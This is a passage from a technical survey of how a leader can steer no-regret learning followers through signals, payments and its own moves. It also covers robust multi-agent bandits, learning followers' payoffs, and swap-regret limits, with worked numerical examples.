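Their main proposal is to use information once, before the repeated game begins. The leader announces its signalling policy, and the followers, who know the payoffs and the odds, work out the best joint strategy for each signal. They then start learning from those probabilities instead of choosing at random. The learning rule is EXP3.P, a version of EXP3 whose regret bound holds with high probability and not just on average. For each signal, the bound is proportional to

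$$\sqrt{KT}\left(4\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\pi^*}}+2\sqrt{\ln\frac{K}{\delta}}\right)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the initial probability of the best action and δ is the accepted probability of error. With two actions and δ = 0.05, raising $\pi^*$ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the bound by about 41 per cent. The improvement is a constant factor, and the bound on the directness gap still shrinks like 1/√T.

The simulations used a learning rate of 0.05 and 50 runs for each of two settings:

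| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good state, ψ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| z | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $y_G$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| $y_B$ | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| Payment for investing | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the "good" signal, in either state | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average payoff if both invest, before payment | 0.885 | 0.102 |

In both settings, followers that went through the preparatory round reached a small directness gap sooner than followers that started at random. This is weak evidence for steering by information, because the signals revealed nothing about the state and investing was already profitable on average without any payment (last two rows). The preparatory round simply started the followers close to the target, with a probability of about 0.99. It also requires followers that can calculate an equilibrium, which no-regret learners do not need to do.

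### Persuading a learning follower

Lin and Chen work out how much a leader can gain from information alone. They compare its earnings with the Stackelberg value, which for persuasion is the most it could earn from a follower that knows the leader's rule and responds optimally. In the example with good and bad days, the Stackelberg value is 0.8 if the leader earns 1 whenever the follower plays B.

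As with payments, the leader needs a margin. The table assumes a million rounds and a contextual regret of 2,000.

| Share of bad days on which the leader recommends B | Share of all rounds with B recommended | B's average when recommended | Guaranteed share of rounds on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.90 | 49% |
| 40% | 70% | 0.67 | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.63 | 69% |
| 55% | 77.5% | 0.62 | 65% |
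| 60% | 80% | 0.60 | 0% |

Lin and Chen prove that if no action of the follower is weakly dominated, a leader facing any contextual no-regret follower can use one fixed rule to get close to the Stackelberg value, without knowing the learning algorithm. The gap shrinks like √(R/T), where R is the follower's regret over T rounds. Here the Stackelberg value is 0.8, and the best guarantee is about 0.69. The leader does not have to announce the rule or be able to commit to it, since the follower learns from its rewards what the recommendations are worth.

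They also show that the square root is unavoidable in some problems. A follower whose average loss per round is δ may be making mistakes in a fraction √δ of the rounds and losing √δ each time, and the leader can lose its whole payoff in each of those rounds.

If the follower has low contextual swap regret, which allows a different replacement action for each combination of recommendation and action, the leader can exceed the Stackelberg value by at most an amount proportional to that regret divided by T. This holds even if the leader knows the follower's algorithm and changes its signals in response to the follower's current probabilities. The proof treats the recommendation and the follower's choice together as one larger signal, and assumes that the follower has no private information.

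In the example, ordinary regret is enough to give such a limit because only A and B matter. A follower that plays B in a share b of the rounds earns the most if those rounds include every good day, but it still earns (0.5b − 0.4)T less than it would by always playing A. This shortfall can't exceed its regret, so with a regret of 2,000, b is at most 0.804. Lin and Chen's general formulas give much wider limits for this case, about 0.07 and 0.87 instead of 0.69 and 0.80, so they are useful for their rates rather than their constants.

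With three actions, a mean-based follower can lose far more. Lin and Chen give it the same payoffs as in the three-action game of Deng and colleagues, but with two equally likely states, X and Y, in place of the leader's moves:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's payoff in X | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Follower's payoff in Y | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader's payoff in X | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Leader's payoff in Y | 0 | 0 | 2 |

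The Stackelberg value is 0, because a follower that thinks Y more likely plays Mid. The leader can't choose the state, but it can reverse the meaning of its signals halfway through. Over 2,000 rounds, with each state occurring equally often in each half, this works out as follows:

| Rounds | Signal | State | Follower plays | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 1 | X | Left | 0 |
| 1–1,000 | 2 | Y | Mid | 0 |
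| 1,001–2,000 | 1 | Y | Left 50 times, then Right 450 times | 900 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2 | X | Mid | 0 |

After the reversal, the follower avoids Mid because of its old record for signal 1, as in the original game. The leader averages 0.45 per round, and the follower again has zero contextual regret but a contextual swap regret of 450. The published table gives the leader −2 for Mid in state X, while the proof uses 0. With −2, the leader would lose 100 overall.

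### Hiding exploration among ordinary recommendations

So far, each follower has stayed for the whole game, but a customer on a review site may choose only once and so has no reason to try an unproven option for the benefit of later customers. According to *Bayesian Exploration* (2016), Kremer, Mansour and Perry began the study of how to encourage such exploration in 2014, with two actions and one follower per round. The leader sees every result, while each follower sees only its own recommendation. Frazier and colleagues (2014) studied leaders that pay for exploration instead. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) points out that payments can distort what the leader learns, since discounts attract customers who care most about price.

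A leader that doesn't pay can mix a few exploratory recommendations with ones that serve the follower. Suppose followers believe that A yields either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, and expect 0.5 from B. Left alone, everyone chooses A, which they expect to yield 0.6. The leader recommends A to the first few followers and finds out which value is correct. It then recommends B whenever A is poor, and also in one third of cases when A is good. In 600 such markets, this would look as follows:

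| | Leader recommends A | Leader recommends B |
|---|---|---|
| A yields 0.9 (300 markets) | 200 | 100 |
| A yields 0.3 (300 markets) | 0 | 300 |

A follower that hears "B" can't tell whether the leader is exploring. A is poor in three out of four cases where the follower hears "B", so the follower expects only 0.45 from A and is better off with B. The leader could explore in up to 150 of the 300 good markets before the follower became indifferent between A and B.

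Slivkins gives a general limit. Let F be B's expected advantage, counting only the cases in which the leader's evidence favours B, and let D be A's initial lead. If the leader explores with probability ε and otherwise recommends what looks best, followers have reason to obey as long as

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{F}{2F+D}.$$

In the example, F and D are both 0.1, so the limit is one third. The limit is below one half because it covers every way of choosing what to explore, including the worst one for the follower. If followers already know that A yields 0.6, F is zero. No evidence about A could then justify recommending B, so the leader could not hide exploration among justified recommendations of B and would have to pay at least 0.1 for a trial.

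The leader can run any bandit algorithm in its exploratory rounds, including one that serves its own aims, such as finding out what is best for a seller or which actions are so bad that a regulator should ban them. The algorithm learns about 1/ε times more slowly this way, but Mansour and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret grows at the best possible rate, apart from an added constant that depends on the followers' initial beliefs. That constant can be arbitrarily large if followers are hard to convince, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of actions.

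This method depends on followers that do not accumulate experience. A single follower that stayed in a market where A yields 0.9 would soon learn that A is better, even when the leader recommends B. One-time followers must understand the leader's rule, trust the leader to follow it, and calculate correctly. They must also accept advice without seeing any evidence, even though the leader may be using them for an experiment.

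### Showing selected histories

*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) has the leader show followers real results instead of recommendations. Each follower sees only part of the history, because showing everyone everything doesn't work. A few unlucky early results can make the better action look worse, and if all later followers avoid it, nobody corrects the mistake. The leader decides in advance whose results each follower will see, so it can't select results that favour a particular action.

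In the simplest design, the leader divides some early followers into small groups. Each member sees only the earlier results from its own group, and later followers see the results from all groups. A group may settle on the wrong action, but a chance run of failures with one action leads its members to try the other. Suppose followers choose between two actions, each with a chance of success between one third and two thirds, and need four results before they rely on an average. A group of five then tries both actions with probability at least 1 in 243. With enough groups, later followers see many results for each action.

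Immorlica and colleagues prove that total regret in this design grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$. Adding a middle level of groups, each seeing the results of only some early groups, reduces this to about $T^{4/7}$ for two actions. The middle groups all choose the better action if it is clearly better, but if the two are close, each action looks better in some groups' samples, so the middle groups explore both. With more levels, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ apart from logarithmic factors, as it does for the best bandit algorithms. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is 10,000 at the first rate, about 2,700 at the second and 1,000 at the third.

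Followers don't have to trust the leader as much here, because an outsider could compare the histories that different followers received. The leader also has less power. It can get followers to try a neglected action, but it can't keep them on an inferior one, because they eventually learn which action is best from the evidence they see.

### Followers that advise one another

Followers may also take advice from each other, which gives an outsider a way to influence them. Suppose n followers face the same K actions. Each explores its own share of about K/n actions and occasionally asks a random other follower which action has done best. Knowledge of the best action spreads, and if all inferior actions fall short of it by the same amount, each follower's regret grows like (K/n) ln T instead of K ln T.

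*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) shows that a single malicious adviser removes this benefit just by recommending actions at random, however many honest followers there are. Each honest follower keeps adding bad suggestions to the actions it is considering, and its UCB rule has to try each one often enough to reject it. The follower eventually explores all K actions, as it would have done alone. The followers do not settle on a bad action, because they test the recommendations, but the tests add to their regret.

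Their remedy is to block advisers whose suggestions turn out badly. The followers divide time into phases of increasing length. If an adviser recommends an action before phase $j$ and the follower does not play it most in that phase, the follower ignores that adviser until phase $j^\eta$, where η is greater than 1. With η = 2, a bad suggestion tested in phase 10 blocks the adviser until phase 100, and another one tested then blocks the adviser until phase 10,000. Honest followers make most of their mistakes early, when blocks are short, so they can soon help spread the best action again. A malicious adviser who keeps making bad suggestions gets fewer and fewer chances to do so.

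With m malicious advisers, regret then grows like (m + K/n) ln T, whatever strategy the advisers use. For 100 actions, 25 honest followers and 10 malicious advisers, the main term of the proven bound is about 41 per cent of its value for a follower on its own. In simulations with these numbers, blocking cut the followers' regret by more than half. This held both when the malicious advisers recommended random actions and when they used private knowledge of each follower's record to recommend the inferior action it had tried least.

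The rule assumes that every follower can consult every other. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, give an example in which it backfires. The honest followers form a line, and each can consult only its neighbours in the line and a malicious adviser shared by all. The adviser times its suggestions so that honest neighbours block one another. With $n$ followers and $n$ actions, the best action may not reach the end of the line until a time on the order of $e^{e^{n/3}}$, which is about $5\times10^{23}$ for $n = 12$.

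The improved rule adds the condition that a follower can block an adviser only if the follower's opinion about the best action has not changed recently. Followers keep listening to each other while they are unsure, and knowledge of the best action spreads through any connected network. Each follower's long-run regret then depends only on the number of malicious advisers directly connected to it. In simulations on random networks, the original rule could do worse than no blocking when half of the possible links existed, and worse than learning alone when a quarter did. The improved rule had lower regret than no blocking at every density tested.

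## When the leader does not know the followers' payoffs

Most of the leaders described so far know what each action is worth to the followers. Without that knowledge, a leader can't tell how much to pay or how far to adjust its own moves. It can try to infer the payoffs from the followers' choices, but a learning follower's choices also depend on its past experience. So how much the leader can find out depends on what it knows about the follower's learning rule and on whether it can pay.

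### Two games that look the same

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that a leader who knows only that the follower is no-regret can't always approach the Stackelberg value. Their proof uses two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. With 0.1 as the small constant in their construction, the payoffs are:

| Leader, follower | Leader's payoff in both games | Follower's payoff, game 1 | Follower's payoff, game 2 |
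|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Down, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, Right is always better for the follower, so the leader's best plan is to play Down and earn 0.1 per round. In game 2, the follower prefers Left whenever the leader plays Up more than half the time, so the leader can get close to the Stackelberg value of 0.5 by playing Up slightly more than half the time.

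Suppose the follower plays Right in every round. A leader that does well in game 1 must almost always play Down, because it earns 0.1 less in each round it plays Up. In game 2 it sees the same choices, so it almost always plays Down there too. Right is the best response to Down, so the follower has almost no regret. The leader earns 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, a loss of 400,000 over a million rounds.

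Always playing Right is not a no-regret rule, because the follower would earn nothing if the leader kept playing Up in game 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the follower track how far the leader's earnings have fallen below 0.1 per round and switch to an ordinary no-regret rule once this shortfall reaches √(gT), where g bounds the leader's expected shortfall in game 1. If g grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so does the follower's regret. The leader rarely triggers the switch, because the probability of a shortfall that large is at most about √(g/T).

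The proof constructs the follower after the leader has chosen its algorithm, so it does not show that a single follower defeats every leader. A leader that knew it was in game 2 could do well. For example, if it played Up with probability 0.52 for a million rounds against a follower with a regret of 2,000, it would earn at least 0.458 per round.

A leader with a reliable bound on the follower's regret could find out which game it is in. Suppose the follower's regret never exceeds 2,000 and the leader plays Up for the first 30,000 rounds. In game 2, the follower must then choose Left at least 28,000 times. In game 1, each choice of Left adds 0.1 to its regret, so it can choose Left at most 20,000 times. The leader loses 3,000 in game 1 and 15,000 in game 2 by running this test. The impossibility proof still holds because it allows the follower enough regret to ignore any test the leader has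 planned.

### Staying inside a best-response region

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the leader estimates, for each follower action, the region of leader strategies to which that action is the best response. In game 2, the region for Left contains every strategy that plays Up at least half of the time. Once the leader knows the regions, it can find its best strategy in each by linear programming and pick the best of these. That strategy usually lies on a border, where the follower is indifferent between actions, so the leader chooses a strategy slightly inside the region and plays it from then on.

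Suppose the leader's cautious version of each region comes within a distance $d_1$ of every point in the true region and stays at least $d_2$ away from all other regions. If R is the follower's regret, the leader's total shortfall from the Stackelberg value is on the order of

$$\frac{R}{d_2}+d_1T.$$

When both distances are on the order of √(R/T), the shortfall grows like √(RT), the same rate as for a leader that knows the payoffs and adds a margin. Zhang and colleagues prove that no leader that plays one fixed strategy can guarantee a better rate, even if it knows the payoffs.

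The leader does not need to recover the payoffs exactly, because the regions stay the same if all the follower's payoffs are multiplied by a positive number, or if every action gains the same amount against a particular leader move. But the leader must know something about the learning rule, and Zhang and colleagues analyse two cases in which it knows enough.

In one case, the follower has two actions and always shifts probability towards the one that was better against the leader's latest strategy, as multiplicative weights with full feedback does. The leader can learn which action is better against a mixture by playing that mixture for one round and checking which action's probability has risen in the next. Earlier rounds don't affect this test, because the direction of the change depends only on the latest round. If the leader also has two actions, it can use bisection to find the mixture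 at which the follower's better action changes. After checking the two extremes, it needs seven tests to locate this point to within 0.01. It is an open question whether a similar search works for followers with more than two actions.

In the other case, the leader knows the exact update rule and learning rate. The multiplicative-weights follower in the running example, with a learning rate of 0.5, moves from one third each to 0.356, 0.338 and 0.306 after one round. The leader can calculate the difference between A and B from these probabilities:

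$$\frac{1}{0.5}\ln\frac{0.356}{0.338}\approx 0.10.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.30 for the difference between A and C. A follower can add noise to its updates to hide its payoffs, but the leader can repeat each move and average the results. If regret grows like √T, the leader can learn the payoffs with a loss on the order of $T^{2/3}$, which is less than the $T^{3/4}$ it loses to the margin anyway.

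Both methods require the leader to see the follower's probabilities. A leader that sees only the actions would have to estimate these probabilities from many rounds, and the probabilities keep changing during those rounds.

### Followers that forget slowly

A leader that doesn't know the update rule can play one strategy until the follower settles on a best response, note the response and move on. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, prove that this works against followers whose regret stays within a known bound throughout the game, provided that no best-response region is too small. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the leader knows from the regret bound how long to wait. But the wait can grow exponentially with the number of strategies the leader tests.

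Suppose the follower responds to the leader's average play so far. The leader wants to see its response when that average is at least 90 per cent Down, then at least 90 per cent Up, and so on in turn. It begins with 100 rounds of Down:

| Response observed to | Total rounds needed so far |
|---|---|
| Mostly Down | 100 |
| Mostly Up | 1,000 |
| Mostly Down | 9,000 |
| Mostly Up | 81,000 |
| Mostly Down | 729,000 |
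| Mostly Up | 6,561,000 |

Brown and colleagues show that the number of rounds the leader needs must sometimes grow exponentially with its number of moves. This happens against a particular mean-based follower in games where the follower has safe actions that do fairly well against several leader moves and earn the leader nothing. To see the follower's best response to one move, the leader has to play that move until it dominates the whole history.

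In the same games, a polynomial number of rounds is enough against any follower with low swap regret, because such a follower can't keep playing a safe action for long when another is better. The leader can also quickly test followers that keep their regret low over every stretch of the game, as online gradient descent does. A mean-based follower can therefore be the hardest to learn about, even though a fully informed leader can exploit it the most.

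Small changes to the leader's average play take far fewer rounds than large ones. After 10,000 rounds of Down, the leader needs about 100 rounds of Up to raise Up's share to 1 per cent, but 90,000 to raise it to 90 per cent. In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) use this difference to design a local search against mean-based followers, focusing on those that respond exactly to the leader's average play. The leader adjusts its average in small steps and stops when no nearby strategy earns it noticeably more.

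Within a best-response region, the leader's payoff changes smoothly, but it can jump at a border. The search therefore has to find the neighbouring regions, some of which may be too thin to hit by random trials. It finds them one at a time and confines each new search to the intersection of the regions it has already found. If the regions are well separated, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the game. It grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable.

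A local search can leave the leader far below the Stackelberg value. In game 2 above, a leader that starts by always playing Down earns 0.1 per round. Playing Up a little more often lowers its earnings, so the search stops at 0.1 and misses the 0.5 that the leader would earn by playing Up and Down with equal probability. But in security games, where the leader divides defensive resources among targets that an attacker might choose, a local optimum is as good for the leader as the global one.

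Good advice about the follower can also shorten the search. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader that has a simulator of the follower or a prediction of its payoffs. They judge advice by how much the leader earns from the strategy it suggests, so a poor prediction of the payoffs can still be good advice. With an accurate enough simulator, the leader needs only a polynomial number of rounds in many games where it would otherwise need exponentially many.

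The advice can also be wrong. A leader told that it is in game 2 might play Up with probability 0.52. If it is actually in game 1, it earns 0.048 per round instead of 0.1. Handina and colleagues prove that, in general, a leader relying on advice about payoffs can't guarantee itself both nearly the Stackelberg value when the advice is good and low regret when the advice is bad.

### Learning payoffs through payments

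Payments offer a more direct way to learn payoffs, but searching for the payment that makes a follower switch actions doesn't work with no-regret followers in general. In the running example, the leader would adjust its payment for B until the follower switched from A, to find the difference between the two actions' rewards, which is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues explain in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that this fails because past payments still affect a no-regret follower's choices.

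Suppose the follower always plays the action with the highest total so far, counting what each action would have earned with its payments. The leader tests each payment for 100 rounds and halves it whenever the follower plays B:

| Payment for B | B's lead over A after the test | Follower plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.0 | B |
| 0.25 | 55.0 | B |
| 0.125 | 57.5 | B |
| 0.0625 | 53.8 | B |
| 0.0313 | 46.9 | B |
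| 0.0156 | 38.4 | B |
| 0.0078 | 29.2 | B |

The leader wrongly concludes that the difference is below 0.008. Payments of 0.0625 or less were too small to make B worthwhile, but the follower kept choosing B because of the lead B had built up in the first three tests.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by adjusting payments after each round. The leader starts by paying 1 for every action, then lowers the payment for actions the follower has just played and raises the others, keeping the sum constant. If the follower is no-regret, the leader's average payments approach amounts that make all actions equally good for the follower. For A, B and C these are 0.867, 0.967 and 1.167, which bring each action's reward plus payment to 1.467. The leader can then infer that A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's and 0.3 higher than C's.

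This works for any no-regret follower, because the payments and choices form a zero-sum game in which the leader tries to minimize what the follower earns. The leader updates its payments using only the follower's choices. But it pays about 1 per round while it learns, which is more than any action in the example is worth. For a given number of actions, halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

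With several followers, the leader tests them one at a time and pays the others 2 to play prescribed actions. It repeats each test for every combination of the others' actions, and uses signals to separate the tests. Without signals, a follower that did better than any fixed action in earlier rounds has negative regret and can respond poorly for a long time before its regret becomes positive.

After learning the payoffs, the leader chooses a target and steers the followers towards it. If each estimated payoff can be off by up to ε, the leader must add at least 2ε to its payments to keep followers from leaving the target. Zhang and colleagues prove that the leader's average earnings after payments fall short of the best it can guarantee by an amount that shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. Learning alone would allow a rate of about $T^{-1/3}$, apart from factors for the size of the game, so the slower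 rate comes from the extra payments needed for steering.

### A bisection that works

Yorulmaz and Başar make bisection reliable by giving each test a new context, a label that the follower sees before it chooses. They assume that the follower keeps a separate learning record for each context, so payments in one test don't affect its choices in the next. Each step also tests two payments, because the follower may be nearly indifferent at one of them.

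The leader keeps an interval that contains the difference in the follower's payoff between its best action and the target. The leader tests payments one quarter and three quarters of the way across this interval. If the follower plays the target in at least three quarters of a test's rounds, the payment was roughly enough. If it does so in at most one quarter, the payment was roughly too small. Any share in between is inconclusive, but at least one of the two tests always gives a clear result.

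If the follower's regret in a test of N rounds is at most √N, the leader allows for an error of 4/(3√N) in each result. For action B and a follower that quickly settles on the better action, the search goes as follows:

| Bracket | Payments tested | Rounds per test | Follower mostly plays | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 256 | B, B | 0 to 0.333 |
| 0 to 0.333 | 0.083 and 0.25 | 2,304 | A, B | 0.056 to 0.278 |
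| 0.056 to 0.278 | 0.111 and 0.222 | 5,184 | B, B | 0.056 to 0.130 |
| 0.056 to 0.130 | 0.074 and 0.111 | 46,656 | A, B | 0.068 to 0.117 |

The midpoint is now 0.093, close to the true value of 0.1. The search has taken 108,800 rounds and about 7,700 in payments. The last step takes most of the rounds, because a no-regret follower can ignore a small difference for a long time. EXP3's proven regret bound for three actions is nearly five times √N, so guaranteeing the same precision would take more than 20 times as many rounds.

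With several followers, Yorulmaz and Başar's bound on the number of rounds is proportional to the number of joint actions. They calculate that the bound for the method of Zhang and colleagues grows with the fifth power of that number. Both bounds are still large for big groups, since ten followers with two actions each already have 1,024 joint actions.

### Learn-Compute-Steer

Yorulmaz and Başar also combine such tests with steering in games with several steps, where the leader sees only the path of play. Their method, Learn-Compute-Steer, does the three tasks in its name in parallel.

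- **Learn.** Out of T rounds, the leader uses about $T^{3/4}$ for tests, or 31,600 in a million. It estimates how much each action is worth to a follower at each point in the game, given what everyone does afterwards. When it has a complete set of estimates, it halves the permitted error and starts again.
- **Compute.** In every round, the leader updates its rule for sending recommendations. It weighs its own payoff against what followers would gain by disobeying, based on the latest estimates. Until the first set is complete, it treats these gains as zero.
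- **Steer.** In the remaining rounds, the leader sends recommendations and uses the payments of *TrajectorySteer*. For two followers and a million rounds, the bonus is about 0.18 and the large payment about 90.

The tests must account for moves that the leader can't see. A follower deciding whether to deviate considers what the others would do at points that play didn't reach. The leader pays the tested follower extra whenever another follower leaves its prescribed plan, so that the other follower's deviation can't make the tested action look worse.

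Up to logarithmic factors, the leader's shortfall from its best equilibrium and the directness gap both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, and the average payment shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$. The first two rates are faster than the $T^{-1/6}$ proven for a leader that knows the payoffs and searches for the target while steering. Separate contexts partly make up for the missing information here.

The constants are very large. The published formula requires about 12.8 million rounds for the first test of a single payment when there are two followers, each with regret of at most √N per test, the payments are the smallest the method allows, the chance of error is 5 per cent per test, and play reaches the decision point in every round. Because tests use only $T^{3/4}$ of the rounds, the leader would finish this test after about 3 billion rounds.

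The plots for the stag hunt and Kuhn poker experiments show only the steering rounds, so they omit the rounds the leader spends learning the followers' payoffs. In the stag hunt, the leader's preferred outcome was already an equilibrium, so the leader's aim hardly conflicted with the followers' incentives.

The assumption about contexts is also strong. A follower must start afresh in every new test and resume its old record when a context returns. Software that runs a separate bandit algorithm for each context would do this. A follower that runs one algorithm for everything would carry experience from test to test, as in the failed bisection above. Yorulmaz and Başar list relaxing this assumption as future work.

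### Followers that are still estimating their rewards

In a principal-agent bandit, the follower sees each offer before it chooses and keeps the offer separate from its reward estimates. If those estimates were fixed, bisection would therefore work without contexts and would find the right payment to within 0.01 in seven rounds. But the follower is still learning, so its estimates can be wrong, and some of its choices may be random.

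A follower's random choices can make a bisection continue in the wrong half of the range. Suppose the follower explores in 10 per cent of rounds, choosing among three actions at random. Even when the offer for B is high enough, the follower plays another action with probability 0.067. With seven tests of one round each, the chance of at least one misleading result can be as high as 38 per cent, and an ordinary bisection never corrects the error. Repeating each test five times and taking the majority result reduces the chance to below 2 per cent, but takes 35 rounds instead of seven.

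*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* measures the leader's regret against the earnings of a leader that knows all average rewards and pays the follower only the true difference in average reward between the follower's best action and the one the leader wants. If the follower learns but doesn't explore at random, the leader's regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. With random exploration, the paper's bound rises to roughly $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

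Repetition doesn't help if the follower's estimates are wrong. Suppose the follower correctly estimates A's payoff at 0.6 but, after unlucky early trials, estimates B's at 0.2. The leader finds that it has to offer 0.4 for B. If B is worth only 0.3 more to the leader than A, the leader gives up on B. A follower that doesn't explore then never tries B again, so its estimate stays at 0.2 and the leader keeps believing that it would have to pay 0.4. The true difference between the follower's payoffs is 0.1, so giving up loses the leader 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per round, or 200,000 over a million rounds.

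The leader can prevent this by paying for more trials before it decides. With rewards between 0 and 1, about 740 trials put the follower's average within 0.05 of the true value with 95 per cent probability. At 0.4 per trial, this costs the leader less than 300. The leader faces a similar problem if it doesn't know its own payoff from each action, because it sees that payoff only when the follower plays the action. A few bad results can make it stop paying for an action that is good for both.

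### Followers that hide their payoffs

A follower can also mislead the leader on purpose. Suppose the leader tests payments for B during the first 100,000 of a million rounds, then sets the payment based on the results. The follower needs only 0.1 to choose B but refuses every offer below 0.3. It loses at most 0.2 per round during the tests, or 20,000 in total. In the remaining 900,000 rounds, the leader pays 0.2 more than necessary, so the follower gains 180,000.

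If a no-regret guarantee covers only the game as a whole, a follower can respond misleadingly throughout a short test phase and still have low regret per round at the end. The follower in the impossibility proof uses the same freedom when it keeps playing Right. Yorulmaz and Başar's followers have low regret within every context, so they can't refuse a clearly profitable offer for most of a long test. But a follower that anticipates how the leader will use the test results has a reason to give up that guarantee.

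## Learning rules that limit what a leader can gain

A follower that expects a leader to steer it can choose a learning rule that limits what the leader gains. If the leader steers through its own moves, a follower with low swap regret keeps the leader's earnings close to the Stackelberg value. Low swap regret does not protect against falsified rewards, so followers that face those need other defences.

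### Why low swap regret caps the leader

Swap regret compares each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which the follower played that action. In the build-up and switch plan, the mean-based follower stayed on Right for 450 rounds because Mid's total still included its earlier losses. A follower that kept a separate record of its rounds on Right would see that Mid's payoff was 1 higher in each of them, and would soon stop playing Right.

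Hartline gives a short proof that covers every game with known payoffs. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the follower plays action b, and let $x^b$ be the leader's average strategy in those rounds. Let $\rho_b$ be what the follower would have gained per round on b by switching to the best single replacement.

1. The follower's swap regret per round is $r=\sum_b\beta_b\rho_b$.
2. In its rounds on b, the follower is within $\rho_b$ of a best response to $x^b$.
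3. If $\rho_b$ is zero, b is a best response to $x^b$, so the leader earns at most the Stackelberg value V in those rounds. A positive $\rho_b$ lets the leader earn more, but at most $C\rho_b$ more, where C depends only on the game.
4. The leader's average over all rounds is therefore at most

$$\sum_b\beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)=V+C\,r.$$

In the three-action game, V is 0 and C is 2. The follower's swap regret of 450 allows the leader to gain up to 900, which is exactly what the leader earned.

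A follower can get low swap regret from ordinary no-regret rules, using a construction by Blum and Mansour that Hartline describes. The follower runs one copy of a rule such as multiplicative weights for each action, and each copy recommends probabilities for all the actions. The follower then chooses its action using probabilities that would stay the same if it used them to pick a copy and followed that copy's recommendation. After each round, every copy learns from the payoffs, scaled by the probability of its own action. For three actions, a million rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the proven bound on swap regret is about 3,600, compared with 2,100 for ordinary regret. Payoffs in the three-action game span a range of 2, so the leader could gain at most about 14,500, compared with nearly 900,000 against a mean-based follower.

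When the follower has only two actions, a bound on its ordinary regret also bounds its swap regret. Deng and colleagues point out that such a follower has only three ways to revise its record. It can replace every Left with Right, replace every Right with Left, or exchange the two. The first two amount to always playing one action, so neither gains more than the regret R. The exchange gains the sum of what the first two gain, so swap regret is at most 2R.

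An ordinary regret guarantee for the follower also limits the leader's gain in constant-sum games, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. The guarantee sets a minimum on the follower's total payoff, so the leader can get at most the rest. Over T rounds, this limit is VT + R, the same as in zero-sum games.

In other games, followers need low swap regret to limit the leader's gain. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove that if a rule has swap regret R on some sequence of rewards, there is a game in which a leader earns R/2 more than VT against it. They design the game to exploit that rule and give the leader $2^N$ moves when the follower has N actions, so a rule with high swap regret can still be safe in a particular game.

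A leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value even against a follower that adapts quickly. Online gradient ascent keeps its regret to the order of √T over every interval of the game. But *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a game with three actions per player in which a leader earns 1/2 per round against it, although the Stackelberg value is 1/3. The leader changes its move each time the follower settles on an action.

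### The leader can still steer

The cap limits how much the leader can earn, but the leader can still steer the follower. A follower with low swap regret also has low ordinary regret, so the leader can bring it to the Stackelberg outcome by playing a fixed mix with a margin, or pay it to choose another action. This can leave the follower worse off. In the game with a Stackelberg value of 3.5, the follower earns 1 per round at the Nash equilibrium but only about 0.5 once the leader has steered it to Right.

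The cap can also take a very long time to have any effect, because C can be large. Hartline's example is this game, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because the follower prefers Right whenever the leader plays Up with positive probability. But when the leader plays Up, choosing Left instead of Right lowers the follower's payoff by only ε and gives the leader 1, so C is 1/ε.

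Suppose ε is 0.001 and the follower's swap regret is √T. After a million rounds, that regret is 1,000, so the follower could have played Left every time. The leader can still average 0.1 per round over 100 million rounds, and 0.01 over 10 billion. Ordinary learning rules behave this way. If the leader always plays Up, a multiplicative-weights follower tuned for a million rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1 plays Left in about 40 per cent of those rounds. The leader gains about 400,000 in total, while the follower loses about 400.

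### Private information and games with several steps

In a Bayesian game, the follower has a private type that can change from round to round, such as a buyer's value for an item. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues show that a leader can beat the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round even if the follower takes the natural precaution of running a separate low-swap-regret rule for each type.

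A small example shows what goes wrong. The follower is type 1 or type 2 with equal probability and learns its type before it chooses. Action A gives it a payoff of 1 when the leader plays X and 0 when the leader plays Y, and action B gives the reverse. A third action, Safe, always gives 0.8 to type 1 and 0.6 to type 2. The leader gets 1 if type 1 plays A or B, or if type 2 plays Safe, and 0 otherwise.

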